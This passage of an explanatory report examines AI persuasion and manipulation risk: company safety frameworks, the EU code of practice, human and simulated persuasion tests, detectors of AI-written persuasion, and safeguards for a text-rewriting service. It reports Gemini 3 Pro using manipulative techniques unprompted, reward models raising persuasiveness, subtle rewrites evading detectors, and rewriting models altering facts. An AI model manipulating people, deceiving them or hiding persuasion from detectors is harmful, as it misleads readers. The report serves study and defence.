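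If a model crossed the threshold, Google DeepMind would have to write a safety case, an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before releasing it to the public. It might also train the model to refuse certain requests, verify users' identities, watch for misuse and moderate accounts. It recommends only moderate security against theft of such a model, partly because manipulation causes harm slowly and society can defend itself. OpenAI may have left persuasion out for similar reasons, so the two companies may disagree more about whether to measure the danger before release than about the danger itself.

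Two features of Google DeepMind's approach limit what it can do about text optimisers. The threshold concerns interactions with the model, but someone who reads an optimised leaflet never interacts with the model that wrote it. The company also considers what other public models can do, so if a rival releases an equally manipulative model with weaker safeguards, Google DeepMind can judge that its own release adds little risk.

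Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, dated 17 April 2026, was the newest the company listed in July. It probably still applied in October, because the company's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) uses a category of lesser risks that version 3.1 introduced. OpenAI has kept its 2025 framework, which OpenAI (2026) described in May as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Google DeepMind and xAI both test for manipulation, and xAI includes its assessment in the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026).

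### The European code of practice

European rules have since led OpenAI to cover manipulation in its paperwork again. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI and Google have signed it. Its safety chapter requires developers of the most capable models to assess the risks of harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and loss of human control over AI. The code defines manipulation as strategically distorting what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

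Signatories must decide in advance how much of each risk they will accept, normally by defining measurable tiers of capability. They must then test their models, reduce any risk that is too high, and report to the European Commission's AI Office.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets these duties and similar ones in California. It counts a single incident as severe harm if it kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in losses, a much lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework's. A million victims losing $1,000 each would meet the financial threshold.

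OpenAI defines three tiers for each of the other risks but none for manipulation. It calls its approach exploratory and argues that companies can best address many manipulation risks through "post-deployment monitoring, rather than model evaluations before deployment". This is reasonable for influence operations, where the harm depends on fake accounts, hidden sponsors and repeated posting that no test of a model can reproduce. But companies cannot use monitoring to find out before release that a new model is unusually good at changing minds, and it does not cover open-weight models that people run on their own computers.

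The code also does not cover most makers of rewriting tools. Its safety chapter applies only to developers of very large models, so a firm that combined a small open model with a reward model would not normally have to test for manipulation.

### Tests on people

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives the fullest public account of a company's tests. The company recruited 610 people in Britain through Prolific, an online survey platform. Some talked to a chatbot instructed to win them over to a position and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The others read flashcards with common arguments for or against the position. Everyone rated their opinion before and after, and researchers recorded whether people were willing to sign a petition or donate to a related cause.

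Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, both beat the flashcards on most measures and did not differ significantly from each other. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often, even when it was not instructed to persuade, but the researchers found no sign that this made it more effective. With groups of a few hundred people, though, they could easily have missed a small improvement.

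Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) gives a figure for the next model. The largest odds ratio on any measure of belief change was 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro, and below the level at which the company would investigate further. This means that the odds of a change were 3.6 times as high after talking to the chatbot as after reading the flashcards. If p is the share of flashcard readers who changed their minds, the share for the chatbot is

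3.6p/(1 - p + 3.6p).

The chatbot's share is 16% when p is 5% and 47% when p is 20%. The card gives neither p nor the odds ratio that would trigger an investigation, so outsiders cannot tell how large the effect was or how close the model came to the limit. The comparison with flashcards also makes the chatbot look somewhat better than it is. It would be fairer to compare it with a skilled human persuader or a longer text on the same subject.

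*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) reports that, across the company's wider set of nine experiments, the model was least effective on health, where researchers tried to change which dietary supplements people preferred. Success in one area, such as investment decisions, also did not predict success in another. A company therefore cannot test a model on political opinions and assume that the result holds for medical claims.

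These tests show what a model can do when told to manipulate people, but not what it could do after training on readers' responses. In the AI Security Institute's experiments, a reward model made small open models considerably more persuasive, so a developer could release a model that passes the tests and someone else could then make it more persuasive. A test that included best-of-k selection with a reward model would give a better idea of this risk.

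### Tests in which a model plays the person

Human experiments are slow and expensive, so some laboratories measure how well one language model persuades another. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a risk report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes such tests on ten newly released models. In these tests, recent reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were much more persuasive than earlier generations.

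Google DeepMind found no such improvement between model generations when it tested people. The two teams used different models and methods, so the results do not contradict each other. Still, a model may be easier to persuade than a person. The simulated juror in the Old Bailey experiment believed invented evidence that a real jury would probably have questioned.

Liu and colleagues also report that a new training method cut opinion-shift scores by 62.36% in the best case, without making models less capable in general. The training seems to protect the model being persuaded, since the researchers describe it as a remedy for vulnerability to persuasion. That could be useful for an AI agent that negotiates or shops on someone's behalf, but it does not make people harder to mislead.

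### Detecting persuasive text

If a company cannot prevent misuse, it might still detect the results. To test whether software recognises persuasion written by AI, Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues built a collection of texts called Persuaficial (*Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, 2026). They started with news articles, posts by diplomats, and arguments from Reddit's r/changemyview, all of which human readers had already labelled as persuasive or not. Four language models then produced new versions of the persuasive texts in four ways: paraphrasing them, making the persuasion subtler, making it stronger, or writing freely from a one-sentence summary. The result was about 65,000 texts in six languages.

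The same four models then acted as detectors, with no examples to learn from, and judged whether each text was persuasive. The researchers scored them with the F1 measure,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall),

where precision is the share of flagged texts that really are persuasive and recall is the share of persuasive texts that the detector flags. The table shows the results of two detectors on English news.

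| Persuasive texts | GPT-4.1 mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Paraphrased by AI | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Made subtler by AI | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Made stronger by AI | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Written freely by AI | 0.90 | 0.81 |

When the models wrote freely, their persuasion tended to be heavy-handed, which made it easier to spot. Subtle rewriting made it harder to spot and lowered detection scores by about 20% on average across the English texts. The other five languages showed the same pattern. GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.40, which implies that it detected fewer than a third of the subtle texts.

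Even the better scores are less impressive than they look, because half of the texts in each test were persuasive. A program that labeled every text persuasive would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. None of the four detectors did noticeably better than that on the human-written Reddit arguments, probably because nearly everyone on that forum is trying to persuade someone.

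Persuasion is also much rarer in most places than in a balanced test. Suppose a detector catches 70% of the posts in a covert campaign and wrongly flags 20% of other posts. If one post in a hundred belongs to the campaign, only about 3% of the flagged posts will belong to it.

The researchers told the models to make persuasion harder to detect, but did not measure whether the subtle versions still persuaded anyone. Some may have escaped detection because they had become less persuasive. Training a text optimiser on belief shift does not specifically reward hiding persuasion, and its output might be easier or harder to detect than the texts in this study.

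### Persuasion, authorship and truth

Even a perfect persuasion detector would not identify misuse, because it would flag a doctor's honest appeal to get vaccinated and could let through a dry summary that misreports a drug trial. Detecting AI-written text and detecting false claims are separate tasks from detecting persuasion.

Modzelewski and colleagues found differences in style between AI and human persuasion. AI versions used a wider vocabulary, repeated fewer words and contained more commas and dashes. These differences are clues to who wrote a text, but they may apply just as well to AI writing that isn't persuasive. The models also used "might" more often when they made persuasion subtler, so cautious wording does not show that a writer is being straightforward. A tool trained to get clicks could drop "may" from a health reminder, while a tool built to avoid suspicion could add it.

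Watermarks and provenance labels also deal only with origin. A text watermark is a pattern in word choice that software can detect but readers do not notice. A provenance label is a signed record of where a file came from and who edited it. OpenAI helps run C2PA, the main industry group that develops standards for such records. Both methods work better for pictures than for short texts. Copying a sentence into a new document removes the record, rewriting it weakens the watermark, and people who run open models can turn watermarking off. A surviving mark would show that a company's model wrote the sentence, but not whether the customer used it honestly.

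### One false claim in a rewriting service

In an invented case, a tea company asks an online rewriting service to make "People with diabetes can replace insulin with our tea" more memorable. The claim is false and could kill someone. The table compares how well various safeguards would handle this request and the accidental change from "may help" to "helps" in a health service's reminder about evening walks.

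| Safeguard | False tea claim | "May help" becomes "helps" | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on purpose | Probably catches it | Misses it | Good for notorious falsehoods |
| Comparison before and after | Misses it | Catches it | Indirect |
| Check against outside evidence | Catches it | Catches it if the sources are clear | Moderate |
| Restricted response data | Misses it | Misses it | Cost estimates only |
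| Logging | Finds it later | Finds it if someone looks | Real cases, unknown success rate |
| Human approval | Depends on who approves | Depends on care | Little |
| Disclosure | Warns some readers | Misses it | Experiments with chatbots |

A model trained to refuse dangerous requests would probably recognise the tea claim, much as GPT-5.2 refused to promote conspiracy theories. It would be less likely to refuse a claim that the tea gives people more energy. The service could instead refuse all health texts, as Meta reportedly once planned to do with its advertising tools, but it would then also turn away a diabetes charity.

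The most direct protection against changes in meaning is for the service to list the claims in the text before and after rewriting and flag any that are new or stronger. When Modzelewski and colleagues had two people check 400 of the AI-written texts, only 88.2% passed every check. About 97.7% passed the persuasion check, so at least 9.5% must have failed because the facts had changed, mostly in minor ways. The models had no reward for changing facts, and most of their instructions told them to keep the meaning, so a tool trained to raise a score could well do worse.

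The tea claim would pass this comparison, because the rewrite could repeat the lie faithfully. The service has to check the claim against outside evidence to catch it. In the Institute's political experiments, an AI fact-checker with web search agreed fairly well with professional fact-checkers. It should be able to check a claim about insulin, but it would have trouble where experts disagree. Neither check would reliably catch text that misleads through its choice of true facts.

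The service could also instruct the tool to be accurate or penalize inaccuracy during training. Both methods reduced deception in experiments, but an instruction alone did little once training rewarded persuasion.

Restricting access to response data addresses a different problem, which is customers training their own tools. If the service shows only the finished text, and not the scores or reader data behind it, the tea company cannot easily do this. The AI Security Institute withholds its conversations partly for this reason, and a small group would struggle to pay for a similar set. A company that already advertises heavily can gather its own clicks, so the restriction mostly affects small operators. The service could go further and rewrite medical claims for clarity only, without using the reward model.

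A log of the customer's request, the drafts, their scores and the final choice would help an investigator establish whether the false claim came from the tea company or the tool, though it would not stop the first advertisement. Investigators can also use logs to find several accounts pushing the same claim. OpenAI has found influence operations by examining how accounts used ChatGPT, but nobody knows how many this kind of monitoring misses. Detailed logs reduce customers' privacy, especially for those who write about health or politics.

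Human approval helps only if the person approving has a reason to say no. The tea company would approve its own lie, but a nurse at the health service might notice that a rewrite had dropped the word "may". The service could employ its own reviewers, but at one minute per text, reviewing 10,000 rewrites a day would take about 21 eight-hour shifts. If they reviewed only the one text in ten flagged by an automatic comparison, it would take about two shifts. It is uncertain how many errors they would catch. People who talked to the Institute's chatbots were bad at noticing false claims, but they were not trained reviewers and had not been asked to look for errors.

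Disclosure relies on readers to protect themselves. In experiments with chatbots, telling people that a message was meant to persuade them weakened its effect. But anyone reading a tea advertisement already knows it is meant to persuade them, so a label saying that AI reworded the text would add little. Telling readers exactly which claim is false would probably work better, but a service that knew a claim about the tea was false would have no good reason to rewrite it.
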